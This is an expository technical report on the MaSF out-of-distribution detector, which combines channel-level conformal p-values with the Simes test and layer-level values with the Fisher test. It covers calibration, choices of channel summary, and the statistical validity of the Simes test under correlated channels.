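# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by combining channel and layer p-values with the Simes and Fisher tests

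## Out-of-distribution detection as a statistical test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. Suppose a neural network has learned to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal. It will eventually receive an OOD input, such as a photograph of a kettle or static from a broken camera. A new photograph of one of the ten animals is an in-distribution input. The network labels every input as one of the ten animals, so a detector runs alongside it to flag inputs whose labels should not be trusted.

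One family of detectors treats out-of-distribution detection as a problem in classical statistics. These detectors compute how unusual each of thousands of measurements inside the network is compared with in-distribution data, then combine the results into a single measure. The best-known is MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), which Haroush, Frostig and colleagues introduced in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (2022).

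### Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs

A classifier computes a raw score for each class it knows. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so an animal classifier shown a kettle assigns all the probability to animals and has no way to answer "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small leads, so a class that leads each of nine others by 5 points of raw score gets 94% of the probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

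The geometry of the networks is part of the cause. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region and stays there. Each class score then changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical coefficients in that region. Because it requires unbounded inputs and pixel values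 are bounded, it does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note. It therefore helps explain why a network tends to be overconfident on inputs like the kettle, but does not prove that it will be.

In the cases the theorem covers, rescaling the softmax afterwards does not help, but changing the classifier can. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence. However, people who deploy a network often cannot change it. Haroush and colleagues call methods that leave the network unchanged "observers", and MaSF is one of them.

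An observer can still learn something from the confidence score by comparing it with scores for normal inputs. In the noise experiment, a randomly chosen real digit received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. So although 91% was misleading as a probability, it was low for a real digit.

The same comparison works on quantities deeper in the network, sometimes much better. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show a giraffe that an object detector labelled "horse" with confidence 0.96. They measured how far the giraffe's internal features lay from those of the known classes and ranked that distance among normal detections of similar size. The giraffe scored 0.002, meaning that only about two in a thousand normal detections were as far from the known classes, while a real horse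 scored 0.92.

A network produces many quantities that a detector could test. Each layer contains many channels, each of which detects one feature. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a channel passes over the whole picture and outputs a grid of activations, one for each position. The network computes all of these grids anyway when it processes an input. Much of the information that distinguishes an unfamiliar object may be gone by the last layer, since training for a fixed set of classes does nothing to preserve it. When Haroush and colleagues restricted their detector to a single late layer, it caught at best about 65% of OOD inputs, compared with 96% when it used every layer.

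### Null hypotheses, p-values and errors

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption under test. Here the null hypothesis is that the input is in-distribution, meaning that the photograph shows one of the ten animals and was taken in much the same way as the training photographs. The test also needs a statistic, a number computed from the input, such as the strongest response of one channel.

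The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the channel responds to a new photograph with 7.1, and 20 in 1,000 normal photographs produce a response at least that high, the p-value is 0.02. The probability that the photograph is normal is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common OOD inputs are, which the test does not measure.

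If the detector flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it will flag about 500 of 10,000 normal photographs, because p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) explains that this holds exactly when the test statistic is continuous. The 5% is the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call the type I error rate. The power of the test is the share of OOD inputs it flags, so if it flags 800 of 1,000 kettles, its power against kettles is 80%. The false-alarm rate can be set in advance using only normal data, but the power depends on the kind of OOD input. A test with 80% power against kettles may have very little against an eleventh animal.

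The test's power also depends on which normal cases it uses for comparison. In an example constructed by Lee and colleagues, half of the detections come in small boxes and half in large ones. Normal objects have a typical distance score of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large boxes, and unfamiliar objects score 2 higher in both. With a single threshold set so that 95% of normal boxes pass, the test misses all the unfamiliar objects in large boxes, because their score of 2 is well below the 10 typical of normal objects in small boxes. Comparing each box only with normal boxes of the same size lets the test detect them.

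### Two versions of the null hypothesis

For a classifier, the natural groups for comparison are the classes, so Haroush and colleagues distinguish two null hypotheses. The first is that the input comes from the distribution of some known class. To reject it, the test computes one p-value per class and flags the input only if the largest is small, meaning that the input is unusual for every known class.

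The second null hypothesis is that the input comes from the distribution of the class the network predicted. Testing it takes only one comparison, and the MaSF experiments use this version. But a rejection can mean either that the input is OOD or that the network misclassified a normal input. If the network labels an ordinary photograph of a dog "cat", the second null hypothesis is false, so a good test will reject the hypothesis even though the photograph is in-distribution. The alarm may be useful to an operator because the label is wrong, but it is a false alarm for OOD detection. Haroush and colleagues derive a bound that allows a nominal 5% test to flag up to 9.75% of normal inputs when the network mislabels 5% of them.

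Both hypotheses concern distributions of images, not just the classes shown. A test is right to reject a charcoal drawing of a horse, even though horses are a known class, because the drawing did not come from the distribution of horse photographs. Lee and colleagues use a looser null hypothesis, that the box contains an object of a known class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) find the same split in work on graph data, where a familiar class from a new source counts as in-distribution for some purposes and OOD for others.

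### Many tests, one decision

If a detector tests 10,000 channels, each at the 5% level, about 500 of them will reject for a normal photograph, so flagging an input whenever any channel looks unusual would be useless. The detector should instead test the global null, the hypothesis that all of a set of null hypotheses are true. For a layer of 64 channels, the global null is that all 64 responses are ordinary. A combination test rejects it when the p-values taken together are too small, but a rejection does not identify which channels were responsible.

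The best way to combine p-values depends on how the evidence is spread across the tests. Evidence is sparse when it is strong in a few tests and absent in the rest, as when one channel that responds to spirals produces an extreme value and the other 63 behave normally. It is dense when it is weak but present in most tests, as when a slight haze over the picture shifts nearly every channel a little. The two tests used in MaSF respond differently to these patterns. The Simes test compares each sorted p-value with its rank and keeps the most extreme result, while the Fisher test adds up the logarithms of all the p-values.

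An example with three independent tests shows how Simes and Fisher differ. P-values of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.8 form a sparse pattern, in which only one test is significant. Simes combines them into a p-value of 0.003 and Fisher into 0.018. With p-values of 0.145, 0.263 and 0.087, no single test is significant, but all three values are fairly low. Fisher then gives 0.076 and Simes about 0.22.

P-values put all channels and layers on one scale. Summing raw activations would not work, because channels have different ranges. If one channel normally ranges from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, a jump to 5 in the second is extraordinary, but in the sum it is lost in the first channel's normal variation. Layers also differ in their number of channels, so a layer with 512 would contribute eight times as many terms as one with 64 and would dominate the total. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) point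 out in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* that p-values also account for direction, since some statistics are suspicious when high and others when low.

The whole computation then runs as follows:

1. Pass the input through the network and record each channel's grid of activations.
2. Reduce each grid to one number.
3. Convert each number to a p-value by comparing it with normal data.
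4. Combine the p-values of a layer's channels into one value for the layer.
5. Combine the layers' values into one statistic.
6. Convert that statistic into the final p-value, using held-out normal data.

MaSF uses the maximum in step 2, the Simes test in step 4 and the Fisher test in step 5. The same framework allows other choices at these steps.

### Where the ingredients come from

R. A. Fisher described his combination test in the textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. He intended it for cases where few or no individual results are significant but the probabilities are "on the whole lower than would often have been obtained by ..." (quoted in Brainder's *The logic of the Fisher method to combine P-values*, 2012). Simes's *An improved Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance* (1986) offered a less conservative replacement for the Bonferroni correction, which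 multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests.

Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, showed that no method of combining p-values is optimal in general, so the choice of rule matters. The argument requires only that if a rule rejects the global null for some set of p-values, it also rejects when every p-value is as small or smaller. Any rule that meets this condition is optimal against some alternative. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, identify these alternatives for the standard rules. Fisher's rule, for example, is the most powerful when all the p-values follow the same density, proportional to p raised to a power between −1 and 0, which concentrates them near zero.

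The second set of p-values above is Fisher's own first illustration. O'Reilly and Stephens (1991) applied several other rules to it in *On Combining Independent Significance Tests*. A rule that uses only the smallest p-value gives 0.239, while Karl Pearson's rule, which applies Fisher's formula to one minus each p-value, gives 0.018. So whether the same data are significant at the 5% level depends on the rule. Haroush and colleagues cite Birnbaum to explain why no OOD detector in their comparison performs best in every case. Birnbaum's theorem covers only independent tests, and a network's channels are not independent, but there is probably no universally best rule for dependent tests either.

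Step 6 of the computation comes from inductive conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and others developed in the 2000s. The method sets aside normal cases not used in training and ranks the new case among them. If the new case comes from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely, so its chance of ranking among the most extreme 5% is at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Papadopoulos applied the method to the last layer of a network, and Haroush and colleagues present their framework as an extension to all layers.

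### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure here because if one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. This report mainly uses the detection rate at 5% false alarms, which is the share of OOD inputs flagged when the threshold is set to flag 5% of in-distribution inputs. This is the power of the test at level 0.05. Even with a high detection rate, most alarms can be false when OOD inputs are rare. If the detection rate is 95% and one input in 100 is OOD, about five in six alarms are false.

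The other common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random OOD input gets a more abnormal score than a random in-distribution input. Guessing yields 50%. If the p-values of in-distribution inputs are uniformly distributed, the AUROC is one minus the average p-value of the OOD inputs, so an average of 0.1 means an AUROC of 90%. Lee and colleagues use this relation. Haroush and colleagues think the AUROC is poorly suited to OOD detection because it gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, and hardly anyone would run a detector with a false-alarm rate of 40%.

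The meaning of published "TPR95" and "FPR95" figures (true and false positive rates) depends on which inputs count as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so its false positives are OOD inputs that the detector accepts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as positive, so their false positives are false alarms. *What Information Matters?* (2026) also defines FPR95 as a false-alarm rate. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, list papers that cite one another and switch between the two senses without mentioning it.

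| Label | Positive inputs | What the number is | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR95, as Haroush and colleagues use it | OOD | OOD inputs flagged when 5% of in-distribution inputs are flagged | the number itself |
| FPR95, first sense | in-distribution | OOD inputs accepted when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted | 100% minus the number |
| FPR95, second sense | OOD | in-distribution inputs flagged when 95% of OOD inputs are flagged | no exact conversion |

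An FPR95 of 20% in the first sense thus means a detection rate of 80%. In the second sense, it means that a different threshold, which catches 95% of OOD inputs, also flags 20% of normal ones. In that case, without the full curve of detection rates against false-alarm rates, we can conclude only that the detection rate at 5% false alarms is at most 95%.

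## From a channel's activations to a p-value

### One number per channel

A convolutional channel's grid of activations may be 32 by 32 in an early layer and 4 by 4 in a late one. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for summarising each channel over all its positions. Testing every position separately would require far more tests, and an ordinary dog at the left edge of a photograph might look abnormal just because most dogs in the comparison data stand in the middle. MaSF summarises each channel by the largest activation in its grid, and the main alternative is the mean.

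A channel compares each patch of its input with a learned pattern, so its maximum measures how well the best-matching patch fits that pattern. Kibinda-Moukengue, Baussard and Beauseroy (2025) give this interpretation in *DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and adapt the maximum to vision transformers. These networks cut a picture into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token, so the maximum runs over the image tokens instead of a grid. It excludes the class token, an extra token that gathers information from the others. A unit in a fully connected layer outputs a single number, so it needs no reduction.

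### Ranking the number

To judge whether a maximum is unusual, the detector needs a calibration set, a collection of in-distribution images that show how the channel normally behaves. Suppose the network labels a new photograph "cat" and the calibration set contains n = 499 cats. Let t be the channel's maximum for the new photograph. Two fractions describe its rank:

L = (1 + number of calibration values at or below t) / (n + 1)

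U = (1 + number of calibration values at or above t) / (n + 1)

L is small when the response is unusually weak, and U is small when it is unusually strong. If t is 2.3 and nine of the 499 cats have a maximum of 2.3 or less, L is 10/500 = 0.02. The other 490 have higher maximums, so U is 491/500 = 0.982.

Each fraction is an empirical p-value, a p-value found by ranking. Every rank is equally likely under the null hypothesis, so the new photograph has a 10/500 chance of being among the lowest ten of the 500, and L is this probability. The formula adds one to count the new photograph. Without the added one, a photograph with the weakest response would get a p-value of zero and fail the test at every significance level, although one normal photograph in 500 has that rank.

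According to *ConfHit* (2026), this argument requires the calibration values and the new value to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. P-values of this kind are called conformal. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses them to test new observations against a reference data set. MaSF does not quite meet the condition at this step, because it ranks each channel against the images that trained the network. The final calibration on held-out images compensates for this.

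### Why the test has two sides

An OOD input can make a channel's activations unusually high or unusually low. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary photographs with close-ups of textures in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. In most channels of its last feature layer, the average maximum activation was lower for the textures. This may be because training teaches channels to respond strongly to the known classes, so an unfamiliar picture often fits none of the learned patterns well. But OOD inputs can also cause abnormally large activations, and the detector ReAct works by capping activations. A test for only high or only low values would therefore miss one of these effects.

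The usual two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of L and U, capped at 1. In the cat example it is 0.04. The doubling is a Bonferroni correction for running two tests, one in each tail.

A two-sided test detects only values at the ends of the distribution. If a channel's normal values formed two peaks, an unusual value in the gap between them could have a p-value near 1. Haroush and colleagues therefore plotted histograms for selected channels of ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each of two classes, they compared the channel values with those of the other nine classes, used as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. The distributions appeared to have a single peak, and the abnormal values lay on both sides of it. *COMBOOD* (2026) also reports a single peak for a coarser statistic, the largest or smallest value in a whole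 layer.

### The missing factor of two

The algorithm in Haroush and colleagues' paper uses min(L, 1−L) as the channel's p-value. For the cat this gives 0.02, half the usual two-sided value, although a footnote includes the factor of two. The halved number would be misleading as a p-value because about 10% of normal photographs would score 0.05 or less, instead of the expected 5%.

In MaSF the missing factor is harmless. Halving every channel's p-value halves the Simes value of every layer, because that value is the smallest of the sorted p-values after each is multiplied by a fixed number. The Fisher statistic is minus twice the sum of the natural logarithms of the layer values, so the halving adds 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, per layer. In a network with 30 layers, the score of every image, normal or OOD, rises by about 42. The order of the scores stays the same, and the final p-value depends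 only on that order.

The upper tail has a more serious problem, because 1−L can be zero. Haroush and colleagues add one to the count to prevent p-values of zero, but this works only for L. If t exceeds all 499 calibration values, L is 500/500 and 1−L is zero. In a network with 5,000 channels, a normal cat photograph would exceed every calibration value in about ten channels on average. A single zero makes the layer's Simes value zero and the Fisher statistic infinite, so many normal photographs would tie at an infinite score. Any working implementation has to prevent this, most simply by using U in place of 1−L.

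### One distribution per class

MaSF ranks an image only against images of its predicted class, because the null hypothesis concerns that class. This can make the test much more sensitive. Suppose a channel detects stripes, and its maximum is usually about 8 for zebras and 2 for horses. The network labels an okapi, which has striped legs, as a horse, and the channel's maximum is 7. That value is extreme for a horse, but it would be unremarkable among all animals because many zebras have similar values.

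Channels in real networks respond differently to different classes. Yahiaoui and colleagues took the channel maxima from one layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and projected them onto a plane with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar points close together. The images formed compact clusters that matched the class labels. The same happened with channel minima and with the share of positions at which a channel was active.

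Dividing the calibration images by class leaves fewer in each group. CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, has 50,000 training images but only 500 per class. Without class labels, as in regression, there is no obvious way to divide the data. Haroush and colleagues suggest clustering the inputs into artificial classes or treating all of them as one class. *COMBOOD* does not use labels. It transforms each layer's extreme values to make their distribution more symmetric and then rescales them to zero mean and unit variance.

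### Storing the distributions

The detector uses only the predicted class's distributions to test an image, but it must store distributions for every class. For a network with 8,000 channels and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, keeping every calibration value would require storing 400 million numbers. Haroush and colleagues instead store percentiles, one number for each combination of class, channel and percentile.

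They spaced the percentiles unevenly. Between the 10th and the 90th they kept only every tenth one, since it hardly matters whether an unremarkable channel has a p-value of 0.3 or 0.4. They sampled the tails beyond the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles more finely, with ten evenly spaced percentiles in each. This gives roughly 30 numbers per channel and class, or 24 million for the CIFAR-100 example.

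Memory also limits how many images the calibration can process at once, so Haroush and colleagues computed percentiles within batches and averaged them across batches. A batch held 1,000 images of a class for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and 500 for CIFAR-100. Averaging makes the estimates more stable but does not improve their resolution, which remains one in 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Although CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, the average of five batch minima is not the minimum of all 5,000 values. To resolve the extremes more finely, they also kept the 200 highest and 200 lowest values across all batches when the calibration set was large enough.

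### How small a p-value can be

With n calibration images, neither L nor U can fall below 1/(n + 1). For 499 cat images, the minimum is 0.002, or 0.004 after doubling. Ranking also ignores how far a new value lies outside the calibration range. If the largest calibration value is 7.9, new values of 8 and 800 receive the same p-value.

Storing percentiles loses a little more precision because MaSF rounds the p-value up when a value falls between two of them. In an example from Haroush and colleagues, the 4th percentile of a statistic is 4 and the 5th is 5. In a test for low values, an observation of 4.01 gets a p-value of 0.05, although it lies almost exactly at the 4th percentile. Rounding up keeps the test conservative because it never makes a normal image look more unusual than it is. But it also weakens the evidence against OOD images, and more so when there are fewer calibration images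 and the percentiles are further apart.

Haroush and colleagues gave half of the total weight to the final layer of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. On three OOD data sets, the detection rate at 5% false alarms fell from between 90% and 98% with equal weights to zero, although the AUROC was still between 86% and 90%. The final layer has 100 channels and each class had only 500 calibration images, so both normal and OOD images received the lowest available p-value. Any threshold that flagged this tied group would have flagged more than 5% of the normal images. Wide layers are especially vulnerable to this problem because the Simes test multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of channels.

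### Maximum or mean

Haroush and colleagues compared the maximum and the mean under four ways of combining channels and layers. They averaged the detection rate at 5% false alarms over 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD data. The maximum was better in all four, by 5.3 to 10.0 percentage points. With Simes for channels and Fisher for layers, the rates were 96.4% for the maximum and 91.1% for the mean.

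Calibrating the final score on held-out images, as the theory requires, gave similar results. With this calibration and the same Simes and Fisher steps, the maximum detected more out-of-distribution images than the mean in all 12 combinations tested, by 0.6 to 25.5 percentage points. The gap was largest when a network trained on house numbers received CIFAR-10 photographs, of which the maximum detected 87.1% and the mean 61.6%.

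The maximum is usually more sensitive than the mean to a local anomaly. Suppose a channel with an 8-by-8 grid normally peaks at 1, and an unfamiliar object raises one position from 1 to 9. The maximum rises by 8, but the mean rises by only 0.125. The mean varies less among normal images, which recovers some of the lost sensitivity, but usually not all of it because neighbouring positions tend to vary together.

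The mean should do better when a change affects the whole image without altering the peak. For example, a slight haze might weaken a channel's response at 60 of 64 positions and leave the strongest response almost unchanged. Yahiaoui and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, though they did not test the mean. Their detector records the range of each channel summary across training images and counts how many of a new image's summaries fall outside their ranges. One summary, the share of positions where the channel is active, depends on the whole grid, as the mean does. The table shows the AUROC for each summary. The "distant" OOD images include house numbers and textures, and the "similar" ones are photographs of other everyday objects.

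| Channel summary | CIFAR-10, distant | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-100, distant | CIFAR-100, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 93.3% | 89.7% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Minimum | 94.3% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 77.9% |
| Share of active positions | 95.8% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 72.1% |

The share of active positions works better than the maximum on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100, most clearly for similar images. The minimum, which MaSF does not use, works better than the maximum in three of the four columns.

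The best way to summarize a channel's grid also depends on the network and on the rest of the detector. Hassan and colleagues replaced the mean with the maximum in the last feature layer and left the existing scoring methods unchanged. This raised the detection rate at 5% false alarms from 69% to 90% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a score that uses only the most informative weights of the final layer. For ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the maximum lowered the detection rate from 33% to 19% when the score was the distance to the nearest training images. Using the mean plus twice the standard deviation of each channel's grid, instead of the mean alone, raised the rate to 61%.

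## Combining the channels of a layer with the Simes test

A layer with 512 channels yields 512 p-values for one image, and the detector has to turn them into a single value for the layer. MaSF does this with the Simes test. Sort the layer's m p-values from smallest to largest and write p(i) for the i-th smallest. The Simes statistic is

S = minimum over i of (m/i) × p(i)

Suppose a layer has four channels with p-values 0.02, 0.03, 0.30 and 0.80. Multiplying them by 4/1, 4/2, 4/3 and 4/4 gives 0.08, 0.06, 0.40 and 0.80, so S, the smallest product, is 0.06. The second product is the smallest because having two of the four p-values at or below 0.03 is more surprising than having one at or below 0.02.

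The test rejects the global null at level α if S is at most α. Equivalently, it rejects if, for any k, at least k channels have p-values of kα/m or less. In a layer of 64 channels tested at the 5% level, for example, the test rejects if one channel has a p-value of 0.0008 or less, if 8 channels have p-values of 0.00625 or less, or if 32 have p-values of 0.025 or less. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, draws these thresholds as a straight line that rises with the rank of the p-value, and the test rejects if any of the sorted p-values lies on or below the line.

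Algorithm 2 in the paper by Haroush and colleagues, which lists the steps of MaSF, mistakenly prints a maximum where the definition requires a minimum. The definitions elsewhere in the paper are correct. With a maximum, the four-channel layer would get 0.80 instead of 0.06. The last product is always the largest p-value, so a single ordinary channel would make the whole layer look ordinary.

### Why the false-alarm rate is exactly α

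For two independent p-values, each uniform between 0 and 1, the Simes test rejects if at least one is α/2 or less, or if both are α or less.

The probability that both p-values exceed α/2 is (1 − α/2)², so the first condition holds with probability 1 − (1 − α/2)² = α − α²/4. The second condition adds only the cases in which both p-values lie between α/2 and α. These have probability (α/2)² = α²/4, so the total probability is exactly α.

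Simes proved in 1986 that the same is true for any number of independent uniform p-values. An argument used in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof. Let R be the largest k for which p(k) is at most kα/m. If the test rejects, each of the R channels with the smallest p-values gets a share of 1/R, and the others get nothing. The shares add up to 1 when the test rejects and 0 otherwise, so the probability of rejection equals the sum of the channels' expected shares.

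We can find one channel's expected share by setting its p-value to zero and recomputing R. The result, R₀, depends only on the other channels. With its actual p-value, the channel receives a share exactly when that p-value is at most αR₀/m, in which case R = R₀ and the share is 1/R₀. Because the channel is independent of the others, this happens with probability αR₀/m given R₀. The expected share is therefore (αR₀/m)(1/R₀) = α/m for every value of R₀, and the expected shares of all m channels add up to α.

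Zhang shows that the result also holds when some p-values are exact copies of one another, provided the groups of copies are independent. This is useful for neural networks because several channels in a layer may respond to nearly the same thing. If all 64 channels of a layer were copies with a p-value of 0.03, the Simes value would also be 0.03.

### Bonferroni, Šidák and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni value is m times the smallest p-value. This is the first product in the Simes statistic, so the Simes value cannot exceed it, and the Simes test rejects whenever Bonferroni does. For the 64 copies, the Bonferroni value is 1.92, which is capped at a p-value of 1. Unlike the Simes test, Bonferroni needs no assumption about dependence. Each channel's p-value has a probability of at most α/m of falling below the threshold, so the probability that any of them does is at most α, however the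 events overlap.

Šidák's test uses only the smallest p-value and assumes the p-values are independent. For m channels at level α, it rejects if the smallest p-value is at most 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). With 64 channels at the 5% level, this threshold is 0.00080, slightly above the first Simes threshold of 0.00078, so Šidák's test can reject in a few cases where Simes does not. But Simes also rejects if the second-smallest p-value is at most 0.00156, and Hemerik's rule of thumb is that Simes has more power when the evidence is spread over several tests.

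The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses the Simes thresholds to identify which individual hypotheses are false while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are mistaken. It finds the largest k for which p(k) is at most kα/m and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values, so it rejects at least one hypothesis exactly when the Simes test rejects the global null. For an in-distribution image, every null hypothesis is true, so every rejection is a mistake. The share of mistaken rejections is therefore 1 if the procedure rejects anything and 0 otherwise, which makes the false discovery rate equal to the false-alarm rate of the Simes test.

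Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector on this connection. They compute several abnormality scores for an image, convert each to a conformal p-value and flag the image if a version of Benjamini-Hochberg with stricter thresholds rejects at least one hypothesis. This is a Simes test on whole scores instead of channels. With 11 scores from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected 97.0% to 98.0% of the images in each of four OOD data sets, compared with 92.3% to 96.0% for the best of the three existing detectors tested.

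Magesh and colleagues also recorded which hypotheses the procedure rejected, which cannot be determined from a Simes value alone. Distances from the class averages in the second, third and fifth monitored layers helped detect inputs from three of the data sets, but not images of house numbers, for which the fourth layer worked better.

### Correlated channels

All the channels of a layer respond to the same image, so their p-values are not independent. This dependence can raise the false-alarm rate of the Simes test above α. Suppose two p-values are never both below α/2, but whenever one lies between α/2 and α, so does the other. The test rejects in three cases: the first p-value is below α/2, the second is below α/2, or both lie between α/2 and α. Each case has probability α/2 and no two can occur together, so the false-alarm rate is 1.5α.

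Dependence between m tests can raise the Simes test's false positive rate by a factor of at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, a result by Hommel that Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022) cite in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*. The factor is about 4.7 for 64 channels and 6.8 for 512, so a nominal 5% test on the 512-channel layer could in principle flag about 34% of normal images. But the worst case requires a peculiar arrangement like the one above, and Hemerik remarks that it is quite hard to find a dependence structure that invalidates the test.

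The Simes test keeps its level when the p-values are positively dependent, which roughly means that learning that one p-value is large never makes the others more likely to be small. Sarkar proved this in 1998 for a strong form of positive dependence, and Benjamini and Yekutieli in 2001 for a weaker form called positive regression dependence. *Generalizing Simes' test and Hochberg's stepup procedure* (2008) confirms that the weaker condition covers a wider class of distributions. One-sided p-values from jointly normal statistics satisfy it if none of the correlations is negative.

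Negative correlations raise the Simes test's false-alarm rate only slightly, if at all. Chi and colleagues cite an example with two negatively correlated one-sided tests in which the nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 5.01%. They also prove a bound for any number of p-values under a weak form of negative dependence, in which the chance that all the p-values in any given group fall below a common cutoff is no higher than under independence. For levels α up to 0.1, the false-alarm rate is then at most α + 2α² + 6α³, or about 5.6% for a nominal 5% test. If some correlations are positive and others negative, as one would expect among a network's channels, Chi and colleagues show only that, for Gaussian statistics, the ratio of the false-alarm rate to α approaches a limit of at most 1 as α approaches zero.

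Magesh and colleagues divide the thresholds by Hommel's factor, which is about 3 for 11 scores, and by a further factor that allows for the limited size of the calibration set. They use Hommel's factor because they do not assume that the p-values are positively dependent. Bates and colleagues proved positive dependence for conformal p-values that share a calibration set, but their proof requires the underlying statistics to be independent, and scores computed from the same image are not independent.

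Correcting for Hommel's factor would make no difference in MaSF because, like restoring the missing factor of two, it would not change the order of the images' scores. The final calibration uses only that order, so MaSF's false-alarm rate does not depend on whether the Simes test is valid for correlated channels.

Dependence between channels can still affect MaSF's power. The general framework of Haroush and colleagues ranks each layer's combined value against that layer's values for the training images before merging the layers. MaSF omits this ranking because the Simes value already lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for the number of channels. If correlations make the Simes values of normal images more variable in one layer than in another, the layers will contribute unequally to the Fisher statistic.

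### What is known for two-sided p-values

MaSF's channel p-values are two-sided, and the theorems on positive dependence do not cover two-sided tests in general. A two-sided p-value is small at both extremes of the underlying statistic, so it does not rise or fall steadily with it. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) points out that two-sided Gaussian p-values can therefore fail to be positively dependent even when all the correlations are positive. A long-standing conjecture, still open, holds that the Simes test nevertheless keeps its level for two-sided Gaussian tests with any correlations.

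Zhang lists or proves the following cases:

- For two tests, the conjecture is true at every level, which statisticians have known since the 1990s.
- For three tests, Zhang gives a computer-assisted proof at the 5% level. It covers three statistics that always add up to zero, for which positive dependence fails.
- For any fixed number of tests, the conjecture is true at sufficiently small levels, but the proof does not say how small.
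- For a sufficiently large number of tests, it is true if each statistic is correlated with at most a fixed number of others. It is also true if the statistics form independent blocks whose size grows very slowly. The proofs do not say how many tests are enough.

None of these results settles the case of a layer with 512 channels, most of them correlated, tested at the 5% level. The maxima of real channels are also not exactly Gaussian, so even a full proof for Gaussian variables would only be a guide.

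*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) disproved a related conjecture by showing that the procedure can exceed its nominal false discovery rate for correlated two-sided Gaussian tests. The excess was small in the first counterexample, where the rate was just over 1.04% instead of 1%. The counterexample does not refute the conjecture about the Simes test, because some null hypotheses in the counterexample are false, while the Simes conjecture concerns the case where all are true, as they are for an in-distribution image.

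### Wide layers and small calibration sets

Representing a layer by its smallest uncorrected p-value fails in wide layers because a normal image can reach the lowest possible empirical p-value in some channel by chance. With the 500 images per class of CIFAR-100, this minimum is 1/501 in each tail, and a normal image reaches it in a given tail of a given channel with probability 1/501. If the 512 channels of a layer were independent, at least one would reach the minimum in a given tail with probability 1 − (500/501)^512, or 64%. Counting both tails, the probability is 87%, and with 2,048 channels it is 99.97%.

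An OOD image cannot have a smaller minimum than these normal images. Ranking its minimum against those of normal images would not help, because an image tied with 87% of them would get a p-value of at least 0.87. Haroush and colleagues use this argument to reject the raw minimum. Their printed formula for the probability is missing the initial "1 −".

The Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of channels but is too conservative. With 512 channels and 500 calibration images, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 512/501, or about 1.02, so the test can never reject at any level, however abnormal the image is.

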